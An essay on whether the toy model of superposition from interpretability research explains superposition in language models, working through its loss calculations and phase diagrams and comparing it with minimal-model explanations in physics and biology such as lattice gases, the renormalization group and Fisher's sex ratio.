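# Do Toy Models of Superposition Explain as Minimal Models? Universality Classes and Language Models

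## The toy model of superposition and its phase diagrams

A toy model of superposition is a small neural network that researchers train on invented data to study how a network can store more pieces of information than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that most later work uses. The smallest network in the paper is trained to compress two numbers into one and then recover both. It has at most four adjustable parameters, whereas the large language models behind chatbots have billions.

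"Toy Models of Superposition", written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, was motivated by the question of why the individual units of a large language model are so hard to interpret. Its small network was meant to show the cause in full. The paper also reports that this network stores information in a few distinct ways, with sharp boundaries between them, and maps those boundaries in a phase diagram like the ones physicists draw for ice, water and steam.

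It is puzzling how a system with four parameters could explain anything about a system with billions. One reply draws on the philosophy of physics, where Robert Batterman and Collin Rice hold that a caricature can explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class, roughly a set of systems whose differences do not affect their large-scale behaviour. Whether this reply works here depends on what the toy model does and which part of its behaviour we hope to find in a language model.

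### Features, neurons and interference

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a floppy ear. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues tried three and worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. This problem does not arise in the toy model, where each feature is one coordinate of the input.

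Much interpretability research assumes that networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activations for an input are the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

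Interpretation would be easy if every feature had its own position in the list of activations. Researchers call these positions neurons in layers where the architecture singles them out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one. Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers, do match a single feature. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues found that single-feature neurons seemed to be rare in language models.

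Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, does not by itself show that a layer is doing this. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, one on each neuron. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but their directions are still at right angles and rotating back recovers them.

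A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore give more than m features their own directions, but reading one feature then picks up error from other active features whose directions overlap with it. This error is called interference, and how much it matters depends on how often overlapping features are active on the same input. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare, and the network may perform better with overlapping directions than without them. Mathematicians have long known a similar result from compressed sensing, that one can often recover a long vector from a short set of measurements if most of the vector's entries are zero.

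### The network, the data and the loss

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues used artificial data with features they defined themselves. The data reflect three assumptions. First, features are sparse. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Second, there are many more features than neurons. Language models store information about so many moderately famous people that the people alone probably outnumber the neurons. Third, some features matter more than others for doing the task well.

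Each input is a vector x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active, is often easier to work with. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the uniform distribution arbitrary and describes an exponential or power-law distribution as equally natural.

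The network multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and so compresses the input into m dimensions. It then expands the result with the same matrix turned on its side:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a vector of biases, one adjustable constant per output, and ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. Column i of the matrix, Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a squared error in which each feature carries a weight Iᵢ, its importance:

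L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The ReLU looks like a small addition, but without it superposition never pays. For the purely linear network the authors adapted an earlier analysis by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, in which the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second is interference, which grows whenever two stored directions overlap. In a linear network, the interference from storing an extra feature always cancels the reduction in the first sum, so the best solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the others. Statisticians call this solution principal component analysis.

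The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. The loss is a weighted sum of terms L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, one for each number of active features, and when p is small the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. When only feature i is active, the signal that leaks into output j is proportional to Wⱼ·Wᵢ. If that product is negative, the ReLU sets the leaked signal to zero, which is the correct output for an inactive feature. Interference between features that point away from each other therefore adds nothing to the loss, as long as they are not active together. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, because it pushes the leaked signal below zero before the ReLU is applied.

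Trained networks behave as this reasoning suggests. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the network stored four features as two *antipodal* pairs, with the two directions in each pair pointing exactly opposite ways. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features as sparsity increased and reached the most important ones last. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes the results for 80 features in 20 dimensions as essentially a rescaled version of the same picture.

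### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is small enough to do by hand. There are two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers [w₁, w₂]. Leave out the bias, give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance I, and write out the two outputs:

x′₁ = ReLU(w₁²x₁ + w₁w₂x₂)

x′₂ = ReLU(w₁w₂x₁ + w₂²x₂)

Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of filling the single dimension.

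With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2, so the error is x₂. Feature 2 is active with probability p, and the square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected loss is Ip/3. With W = [0, 1], the roles are reversed and the expected loss is p/3.

The antipodal solution is W = [1, −1]. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller, and the output for the smaller is zero, so both outputs are off by the smaller value. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has an average square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams,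 and Regularization* contains the same three expressions, obtained with a computer algebra program.

Almost everything of interest follows from how the loss scales with p. Dropping a feature adds a loss proportional to p, because the network errs every time the feature occurs. Making two features share a dimension adds a loss proportional to p², because the network errs only when both occur at once. As p falls, the loss from sharing therefore falls faster than the loss from dropping.

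When I is at most 1, the antipodal solution's real competitor is the one that ignores feature 2. Setting (1 + I)p²/6 below Ip/3 and cancelling gives the condition

p < 2I/(1 + I)

When I is above 1, the competing solution ignores feature 1, and the condition becomes p < 2/(1 + I). On a plot of importance against density, these two curves mark out three regions. In one, the network ignores feature 2. In another, it uses the dimension for feature 2 alone. In the third, on the sparse side, the two features share the dimension.

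If the second feature has a tenth of the importance of the first (I = 0.1), the boundary lies at p = 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

| Solution | Formula | Loss at p = 0.05 | Loss at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore feature 2, W = [1, 0] | Ip/3 | 0.0017 | 0.017 |
| Ignore feature 1, W = [0, 1] | p/3 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| Antipodal, W = [1, −1] | (1 + I)p²/6 | 0.0005 | 0.046 |

Sharing gives less than a third of the loss of ignoring feature 2 when each feature is active one time in twenty, but nearly three times the loss when each is active half the time.

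With I fixed, the best available loss is continuous as p rises through the boundary, but its slope drops abruptly by half. On the sparse side the best loss is (1 + I)p²/6, and its slope is (1 + I)p/3, which reaches 2I/3 at the boundary. On the dense side the best loss is Ip/3, and its slope is I/3 throughout. When I = 0.1, both formulas give a loss of about 0.0061 at the boundary, and the slope drops there from 0.067 to 0.033. The best value of w₂ jumps from −1 to 0 at the same point. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Two solutions exist on both sides of the boundary, their losses cross there, and the best solution changes abruptly. The melting of ice has the same form, with free energy in place of the loss.

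The same arithmetic shows that superposition here depends on the ReLU. Without it, the antipodal network outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ even when these are negative. Each output is then off by the full value of the other feature, whether or not the two features collide, and the expected loss rises to (1 + I)p/3. This loss is proportional to p rather than p², and it is higher than the loss of either alternative at every density, so superposition is never optimal.

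The bias I left out also shifts things a little.

If the network ignores feature 2, a bias lets it output the feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero, which lowers the resulting loss from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the antipodal solution keeps a bias of zero, the boundary at I = 0.1 moves from p = 0.18 to p = 0.16.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only three hand-picked candidates. According to the formulas, two equally important features should share the dimension at every density below 1. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, let both weights vary freely in the network without a bias and found that above a density of about 0.58, another solution, with two equal weights of the same sign, has a lower loss. The hand calculation is therefore reliable where features are sparse but not where they are dense.

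### The diagrams that training produces

Training may not find the solution that a calculation shows to be best, so Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature network across the whole map. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. They coloured the point by the length of the second feature's direction and how far it overlapped with the first feature.

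The trained diagram has the same three regions as the calculated one, and they look to be in the same places, though the trained diagram is blurred near the point where the regions meet. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and Tom McGrath of DeepMind each independently reproduced these diagrams.

McGrath also calculated the expected loss exactly for this case, again without the bias. In his comment on the paper, he reports that the best weights often resemble the three candidates but differ from them in size. In part of the phase diagram, the best solution changes smoothly from one form towards another as the sparsity changes, which explains the blur. Elsewhere there are two separate minima, and the best solution switches abruptly between them. The first-order transition is therefore exact for the comparison of the three fixed candidates. For the network with free weights, it describes some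 of the boundaries, but the changes near the point where the boundaries meet are more gradual than in the diagram for the fixed candidates.

The authors repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, treating the third as the extra one. There are now two ways to share. The extra feature can form an antipodal pair with one of the others, or the other two can pair up and leave the extra feature a dimension of its own. The costs follow from the earlier ones if the first two features have importance 1, the third has importance I, and the bias is again absent:

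- dropping the extra feature costs Ip/3;
- dropping one of the others costs p/3;
- pairing the extra feature with one of the others costs (1 + I)p²/6;
- pairing the two others costs p²/3.

Adding one feature and one dimension leaves the boundary between dropping and sharing unchanged below I = 1, at p = 2I/(1 + I). Above I = 1, the extra feature keeps its own dimension at every density below 1, because pairing the other two gives a lower loss than dropping one of them. Elhage and colleagues did not include the arrangement in which all three features overlap with one another, so this diagram, too, compares only a few candidate arrangements.

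*Toy Models of Superposition* found its clearest first-order transition in trained networks in another set-up, with five equally important features in two dimensions. When every feature has a density of 0.05, the best solution is a regular pentagon. As one feature was made rarer, the pentagon at first only deformed, with the other four directions moving towards the rare feature's. Once that feature was roughly two and a half times rarer than the others, the solution switched to two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature was no longer stored.

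Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is bad at moving between such arrangements and often gets stuck in the worse one. The stuck networks made it possible to plot the loss of each arrangement on both sides of the switch, and the two curves cross.

### Many equal features and their geometry

More outcomes are possible with many features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 features of equal importance and sparsity. They report that these numbers hardly matter. The number of features makes no difference once it is far larger than the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns.

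"Toy Models of Superposition" counts the stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since a stored feature contributes about 1 and an ignored one about 0. Dividing the 30 dimensions by this count gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. This average falls as the data become sparser and the network stores more features, but it levels off at two values, 1 and 1/2. It stays at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where the features form antipodal pairs and each pair shares one dimension.

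An average can hide a good deal, so the authors also defined a dimensionality for each single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The top line measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the bottom line how many features, itself included, share its direction. A feature in an antipodal pair has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. When the authors plotted this number for every feature at every sparsity, the points gathered on a handful of fractions, each belonging to a definite shape:

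| Dimensionality | Arrangement of the features |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | triangle |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair |
| 2/5 | pentagon |
| 3/8 | square antiprism |
| 0 | not stored |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons would arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere. The two problems are similar because, when the stored features all have length 1, the biases are zero, and only one feature is active at a time, the part of the loss that depends on the features' arrangement is also an energy of points on a sphere, though its formula is unusual.

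The solutions in 30 dimensions also tend to split into small shapes in orthogonal subspaces, and features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other. This explains why no points in the plot gather at 3/5. Five features in three dimensions could form a triangular bipyramid, with an average of 3/5 of a dimension each. Three of these features form a triangle and have 2/3 each, while the other two form an antipodal pair on a separate axis and have 1/2 each.

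The two-feature diagram shows superposition as a single region, but with 400 features that region contains many arrangements with boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues compare superposition to ice, which has several crystal forms, although everyday language distinguishes only ice, water and steam.

### What the authors did and did not claim

Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change in general, not in the stricter sense of statistical physics. In that stricter sense, a phase transition is a singularity that appears only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and the corresponding change in any finite system is steep but smooth. The toy model's two-feature transition needs no infinite limit, because the jump comes from comparing a few separate solutions, which is possible in a system of any size.

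The same network also has a different transition that is closer to what physicists mean by "phase transition". Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, gave all features equal importance, used up to 10,000 of them, and increased the number of dimensions. Networks with few dimensions stored only some of the features, even though all the features were alike. As the number of dimensions grew, the stored fraction rose continuously until every feature was stored. The point at which this happens becomes sharp only in the limit of a very large system. Both transitions are called phase transitions, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

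On the larger question, whether any of this holds for real networks, the authors of 2022 were cautious. They wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". What they could offer were rough agreements with things that researchers had already seen:

- A version of the toy model with nonlinear hidden neurons develops clean and polysemantic neurons side by side, as real layers do.
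- In the image classifier InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, which fits the toy model if deeper layers detect rarer things.
- Neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and the features one would expect there, such as "the word *die* in a German text", are very sparse.

These agreements are weak evidence because they are qualitative, the authors knew of the observations beforehand, and all of them concern polysemantic neurons, which can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights, combined with a training penalty favouring sparse activations, produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

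The authors expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to generalize. They were much less sure of the geometry, which seemed to them almost "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly specific to the toy model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes are often cleaner when more features share the space and training runs longer.

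### Three things one might want explained

The claim that the toy model explains superposition in language models could mean that it explains why superposition occurs at all, at what sparsity and importance features begin to share dimensions, or which geometry they form when they do. People tend to conflate these three claims, and the two-feature calculation shows why they should be kept separate.

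Drop the assumption that active features take uniform values, and let the values follow any distribution of non-negative numbers. Write A for the average square of an active value and B for the average square of the smaller of two such values. Ignoring feature 2 now costs IpA and the antipodal solution costs (1 + I)p²B. For I up to 1, sharing wins when

p < IA / ((1 + I)B)

The smaller of two values can never exceed either of them, so B is at most A and the threshold is at least I/(1 + I). For any distribution, then, superposition beats dropping the feature below some density. This conclusion assumes only sparse features, a nonlinearity that removes negative interference, and a loss that counts both kinds of error. If a language model shares these properties, there is at least some reason to expect superposition there too.

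The position of the boundary is far more sensitive to the data. For two equally important features with uniform values, the formula puts the boundary at p = 1. Shi and colleagues find it at p = 1/2 in the same case when the features are either on or off, so that A and B are both 1. Elhage and colleagues regarded this choice of feature values as arbitrary, but it changes the boundary's position by a factor of two. Predicting the position in a language model would require knowing how sparse and how important the model's features are, and Elhage and colleagues listed measuring both among their open questions.

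The geometry depends on still more factors. Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons are all forms of superposition, and which has the lowest loss depends on exactly how the network penalizes collisions. Shi and colleagues note that the shapes change with the training objective and with correlations in the data. A language model could therefore be full of superposition and contain no pentagons, which would not count against the view that the toy model explains only the first of the three facts.

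## The view that irrelevance of detail explains

The toy model gets most things about a language model wrong. It has one hidden layer where a language model has dozens, it is given its features instead of learning them from text, and its only task is to copy its input. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a caricature can explain a pattern in many unlike systems if somebody can show why all these systems, the caricature included, display the pattern even though they differ in almost everything else. They reject the view, found in most philosophical accounts of modelling, that a model explains only as much as the things it gets right explain.

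### Accuracy and explanation

Batterman and Rice oppose what they call common features accounts, which hold that a model explains by accurately sharing the relevant features of its target, and that its falsehoods don't undermine the explanation because they concern irrelevant features. These accounts differ over which features are relevant, and Rice (2020) surveys the main versions in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*. Michael Strevens takes the relevant features to be the causes that make a difference to the outcome. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, writing about neuroscience, want a model's variables to correspond to the parts and activities of a mechanism. Angela Potochnik allows a model to distort some of the causes that make a difference, as long as it accurately represents the ones that matter to the research programme.

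Interpretability researchers mostly think of explanation in the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field, which studies how trained networks compute what they do, as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations. Such explanations suit someone who wants to know how one network performs one task, but the toy model is meant to explain why networks of many kinds should store more features than they have dimensions. Batterman and Rice's account deals with patterns of this sort, which recur across systems with different inner workings.

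Batterman and Rice argue that common features accounts conflate how accurate a model must be with what makes it explanatory. Suppose that a model reproduces a pattern only if it shares three particular features with the real systems. Someone who learns this knows how accurate a model must be and which models to reject. She may still not know why only those three features matter when the real systems have thousands of others. For Batterman and Rice, whatever accounts for this is what makes the model explanatory.

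### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is a model of a fluid that leaves out nearly everything about real fluids. Real molecules move at any speed in any direction, and attract and repel one another at a distance. In a lattice gas automaton, particles sit on the points of a regular grid and time advances in steps. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, in *Simple Lessons from Complexity* (1999), describe a version on a hexagonal grid as a kind of square dance. Each particle carries an arrow that points in one of six directions, and each step has two parts:

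1. Every particle moves to the neighbouring point in the direction of its arrow.
2. At every point where the arrows now add up to zero, all of them turn through 60 degrees.

Two particles that meet head-on therefore leave along a different axis, and three that meet at equal angles leave along the three directions in between. Particles whose arrows do not cancel pass straight through one another. No particle appears or disappears. Collisions also leave the total momentum unchanged, because arrows that add up to zero still add up to zero after turning together.

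Nobody would mistake this for a description of water. But average over thousands of particles and thousands of steps, and the motion is that of a fluid. Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti, in *A Poiseuille Viscometer for Lattice Gas Automata*, tested this in the simplest case, a channel between two walls with a uniform force pushing the fluid along. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, predict that the speed at distance y from one wall of a channel of width H is

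u(y) = (g / 2ν) · y(H − y)

where g is the force per unit of mass and ν is the viscosity. The curve is a parabola, zero at both walls and highest in the middle. The automaton's momentum profile agreed well with it.

Goldenfeld and Kadanoff trace the success to three properties that the automaton shares with real fluids. Particles influence only their immediate neighbours (locality), particles and momentum are conserved (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (symmetry).

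Physicists learned how much these properties matter by building lattice gases that lacked them. In *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, Boghosian recounts that Kadanoff and Jack Swift tried a square grid in 1968. Their model carried sound waves, as a fluid should, but how fast the waves died away depended on their direction relative to the grid. A grid on which each point has six neighbours is symmetric enough to remove this flaw, which is why *Simulating Three-Dimensional Hydrodynamics on a Cellular-Automata Machine* calls such a grid crucial.

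The model must also conserve exactly the quantities that a fluid conserves. If the only collisions were between head-on pairs, the hexagonal automaton would conserve momentum separately along each of its three axes, whereas a two-dimensional fluid conserves only two components. *Correlations and Renormalization in Lattice Gases* gives this as the reason the three-particle collision is essential.

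Beyond that, the rules hardly affect the form of the flow. Kadanoff had expected this in *Physics Today* (1986), since the Navier–Stokes equations follow from the fluid's conservation laws. According to *Integer Lattice Gases*, on a grid with enough symmetry, the form of the fluid equations depends only on the collisions conserving mass and momentum and nothing else. Changing the collision rules does change the viscosity ν, which makes the parabola in the channel taller or flatter, but it remains a parabola.

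### Three questions about shared features

At this point a defender of common features accounts could claim victory. The automaton and water both have locality, conservation and symmetry, so why not say that the automaton explains the parabola by having them? Batterman and Rice agree that the two share these features. They deny that citing the features is enough, because it leaves three questions unanswered:

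- Why are these common features necessary for the behaviour to occur?
- Why are the other details, in which the systems differ, irrelevant to it?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common at all?

On their view, the explanation consists of the answers, and the question about irrelevance comes first. Once someone has shown which details make no difference, the remaining features are the ones that do. The list of common features is then a by-product of the explanation.

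Modellers declare a detail irrelevant whenever they leave it out of a model. Batterman and Rice also require a demonstration that the detail is irrelevant, and it must cover the real systems as well as the model. Physics has such a demonstration for fluids and magnets.

### The renormalization group

The demonstration comes from the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages out small-scale detail to find which parameters still matter at large scales. An example from probability theory includes every step of the demonstration and needs little mathematics.

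The probability distributions with average zero and variance one form a space of possible systems, in which each distribution is a point. Examples include the distributions of a coin toss scored as plus or minus one, a suitably shifted and scaled die roll, and a lopsided lottery.

The same transformation applies to every point. It first adds two independent draws from the distribution, which is the averaging step because the two values can't be recovered from their sum. It then divides the sum by √2, which is the rescaling step because it restores the variance to one. The result has its own distribution, so the transformation has moved the point elsewhere in the space. Repeating the transformation makes each point flow along a path.

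To see where the paths lead, describe each distribution by its cumulants, a series of numbers in which κ₂ is the variance, κ₃ measures lopsidedness and κ₄ measures the weight of the tails. Adding two independent copies doubles every cumulant, and dividing by √2 divides the nth by 2 to the power n/2. One step therefore gives

κₙ′ = 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ

Each step leaves the variance unchanged, shrinks the lopsidedness (κ₃) to about 71 per cent of its previous value and halves the tail measure (κ₄). After ten steps, which combine 1,024 draws, κ₃ has fallen to 1/32 of its original value and κ₄ to about a thousandth. The differences between the coin and the die disappear, and both distributions converge to the bell curve. The bell curve is a fixed point, because adding two draws from it and dividing by √2 gives the same bell curve. The distributions that flow to it make up its basin of attraction,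 and the systems in one basin form a universality class.

In physics, each point in the space is a possible material or model, described by a formula for the energy of its parts. The averaging step replaces each block of neighbouring atoms with a single unit, and rescaling shrinks the picture until these units are as close together as the atoms were. As the two steps are repeated, most of the parameters that distinguish one substance from another shrink. A few grow, such as the distance from a critical temperature, and an experimenter has to tune those.

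The Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, shows how precise the results can be. Below the temperature T_c at which a magnet loses its magnetism, the magnetization varies as (T_c − T)^β. Boghosian gives β as 1/8 for every system with this up–down symmetry in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three. If the arrows can turn in any direction, β in three dimensions becomes about 0.36. So β depends on the symmetry and the number of dimensions but not on what the system is made of.

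The method answers all three questions together. The differing details are irrelevant because their parameters shrink towards zero. The common features are necessary because changing them sends the system to a different fixed point, as happens when a magnet's symmetry changes or when random numbers have infinite variance. Different systems share these features because a system without them would be in another basin and would not show the behaviour. Marc Lange and other critics do not accept this last answer. The lattice gas fits the same pattern. Boghosian describes its purpose as inventing a fictitious small-scale dynamics whose averaged behaviour falls in the same universality class as the real fluid.

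Physicists used the term "minimal model" in this sense before philosophers did. Goldenfeld (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, holds that a minimal model represents its whole class, so adding realistic detail makes the calculation harder without changing the leading large-scale behaviour. He sides with Batterman and Rice and thinks they describe what physicists actually do.

His best example is superconductivity. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer replaced the complicated attraction between electrons in a metal with a single constant V. The energy gap that keeps the metal superconducting then depends on V through the factor exp(−1/N(0)V), where N(0) measures how many electron states are available. William McMillan later restored much of the detail to calculate transition temperatures for real materials. His formula has the same exponential structure with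 corrected constants, and reduces to the simple one when the attraction is weak.

Two of Goldenfeld's points matter for superposition. The first is that universality does not require a critical point, where fluctuations extend over all scales. For example, the size of a long polymer chain in solution grows as a fixed power of its length, about 3/5, whatever the links consist of and without tuning the temperature to a special value. The toy model's two-feature transition is first-order and has no scale-free fluctuations, but that alone does not rule out universality. The second point is that a minimal model makes sense only in some limit, such as a very weak attraction or a very long chain. Anyone who calls the toy model minimal must therefore specify a limit. Plausible candidates are a feature density that goes to zero, and numbers of features and dimensions that grow with their ratio fixed.

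Whether a subject has suitable limits is partly luck. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff note that the scales of length, energy and time are separated in physics, but warn that "we might not be so lucky" in biology or economics.

### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice's other main example comes from biology and needs no renormalization. Many animal species produce about as many sons as daughters, although they differ in how they determine sex, how many mates an animal has and how long it lives. In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained the 1:1 ratio without mentioning these differences.

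Suppose that a parent spends a share s of its resources on sons and the rest on daughters, while the population as a whole spends a share s̄ on sons. Every grandchild has one father and one mother, so all the sons of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as all the daughters. A parent's expected number of grandchildren is then proportional to

s/s̄ + (1 − s)/(1 − s̄)

If the population spends 40 per cent of its parental resources on sons (s̄ = 0.4), a parent that has only sons scores 2.5 and one that has only daughters scores 1.67, so a tendency to produce sons spreads. Above 50 per cent, parents that have daughters do better. Some parents can gain by changing unless s̄ is one half. If a son takes the same resources to raise as a daughter, equal spending produces equal numbers of each.

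The argument assumes a very large population and random mating, and it leaves out almost all genetics. No single transformation shrinks all these distortions, so biologists have had to check them one by one.

If only one son in ten survives to breed, a newborn son is a tenth as likely to have offspring, but each survivor has ten times as many, so the predicted sex ratio stays the same. Harems, in which a few males father most of the young, don't change it either, for the same reason. Restricting who can mate with whom does change it. William Hamilton showed in 1967 that if n mothers lay their eggs together and the young mate only within that group, the best share of sons is (n − 1)/2n. This is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as n grows. The share is lower in small groups because brothers compete for the same few mates. Mating across the wider population is therefore one of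 the necessary features, while high mortality among adult males is not.

*Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) extends the account to a model of stock-market crashes, and cites Fisher's case as evidence that a minimal model need not use the renormalization group in the way that models of phase transitions do. This makes the account available to subjects with no averaging step. Relying on robustness results instead loses some generality, because they cover only the changes that somebody has tried, while renormalization covers every system in a basin of attraction, including systems that nobody has thought of.

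### When may one use an idealized model?

Rice has since defended a more modest claim. In his 2020 paper, he argues that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system's behaviour if both belong to the same universality class, even when nobody can explain why the class exists. The two need not share a class, because a model can be connected to its target in other ways. Sharing a class is also not sufficient for an explanation, because it only justifies drawing conclusions from the model. A full explanation also has to show how the behaviour would have changed if the features it depends on had been different.

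His example shows how one might establish membership in practice. The Eden model of growth starts with one occupied point on a grid and keeps occupying random empty points next to occupied ones. Although its cells are identical, immobile and immortal, the model belongs to the Kardar-Parisi-Zhang class, whose members grow rough edges with a roughness exponent of 1/2 and a growth exponent of 1/3. Juan Bonachela and colleagues measured such exponents in bacterial colonies. One exponent did not reliably match the model's, so they replaced the model's changing noise with noise that is random but fixed in place. This put the model in a different class, whose exponents did match those of the colonies.

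Rice's later *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (2022) adds a case in which physicists were misled by a resemblance between two models of avalanches in a sandpile. The models differ in whether toppling grains move to a set neighbour or to random ones. Both produce avalanches of all sizes, so physicists first took them to share a universality class. When Asa Ben-Hur and Ofer Biham compared further exponents, they found that the models belong to different classes.

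The same paper contains Rice's main argument against looking for common causes. One system may produce a pattern through features A and B, another through C and D, and a third through E and F. Describing these features more and more abstractly may not reveal anything they share that is sufficient for the pattern. In a widely used model of flocking, for instance, the pattern depends on the units propelling themselves, aligning with their neighbours and neither appearing nor vanishing, and on the flock picking a common direction that nothing in the rules favours. It doesn't depend on where the birds or bacteria get their energy or on the mechanism that keeps their speeds alike. According to Rice, the explanation of such a pattern consists of information about how it depends on the features that define the class and why the remaining features are irrelevant. The defining features may need other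 parts of each system to produce the pattern, and those parts can differ from system to system.

### What superposition would need

No philosopher appears to have applied this account to toy models of superposition, though Páez and Sullivan address related questions. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, asks how simple stand-ins help people understand opaque models. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats machine-learning models used in science as toy models of what scientists use them to study. The application that follows is a reconstruction, and Batterman and Rice might not endorse it.

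Interpretability researchers use "universality" to mean that the same features or algorithms recur in many networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports mixed evidence for this. Universality in this sense is different from belonging to the same universality class, since two networks could have no features in common and still both store more features than they have dimensions, for the same reason.

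Fisher's model resembles the toy model more closely than the lattice gas does, because it too derives a pattern from the optimum of a trade-off. In Fisher's model, a parent that has more sons has fewer daughters, and in the toy model, storing an extra feature reduces the error on that feature but causes interference with others. Natural selection and gradient descent are supposed to bring real systems close to the optimum, but either can fail to do so.

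The analogy is limited because the best sex ratio depends on what other parents do, whereas the toy network minimizes a fixed loss. More importantly, Fisher's argument still yields one half after many changes to the model, but the toy model's boundary between dropping and sharing changes even when feature values are switched from uniform to on-or-off.

That sensitivity would not worry a physicist much. Goldenfeld and his students found that the onset of turbulence in a pipe belongs to a known universality class, but they never tried to predict the flow rate at which turbulence begins, because such thresholds are not universal. The viscosity of a lattice gas is not universal either. By the same reasoning, Batterman and Rice's account does not support predictions about the density at which a language model's features begin to share dimensions, and probably not about pentagons. It suits the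 more general claim that superposition occurs when features are sparse. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives much the same reason for studying the Ising model, which is to learn when a phase transition is possible at all.

The two-feature calculation does give a more precise result that might be universal. For every distribution of feature values, the loss scales as p when a feature is dropped and as p² when two features share a dimension.

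#### Why are the common features necessary?

For superposition, the candidates are a shortage of dimensions, features that are rarely active, a nonlinearity that removes some of the interference, and a loss that penalizes both missing features and false ones. The toy model already gives part of an answer, since sharing a dimension never beats dropping a feature without the ReLU, and dropping wins even with the ReLU when the data is dense enough. For the answer to count, superposition would also have to disappear from larger networks when any one of these conditions is removed.

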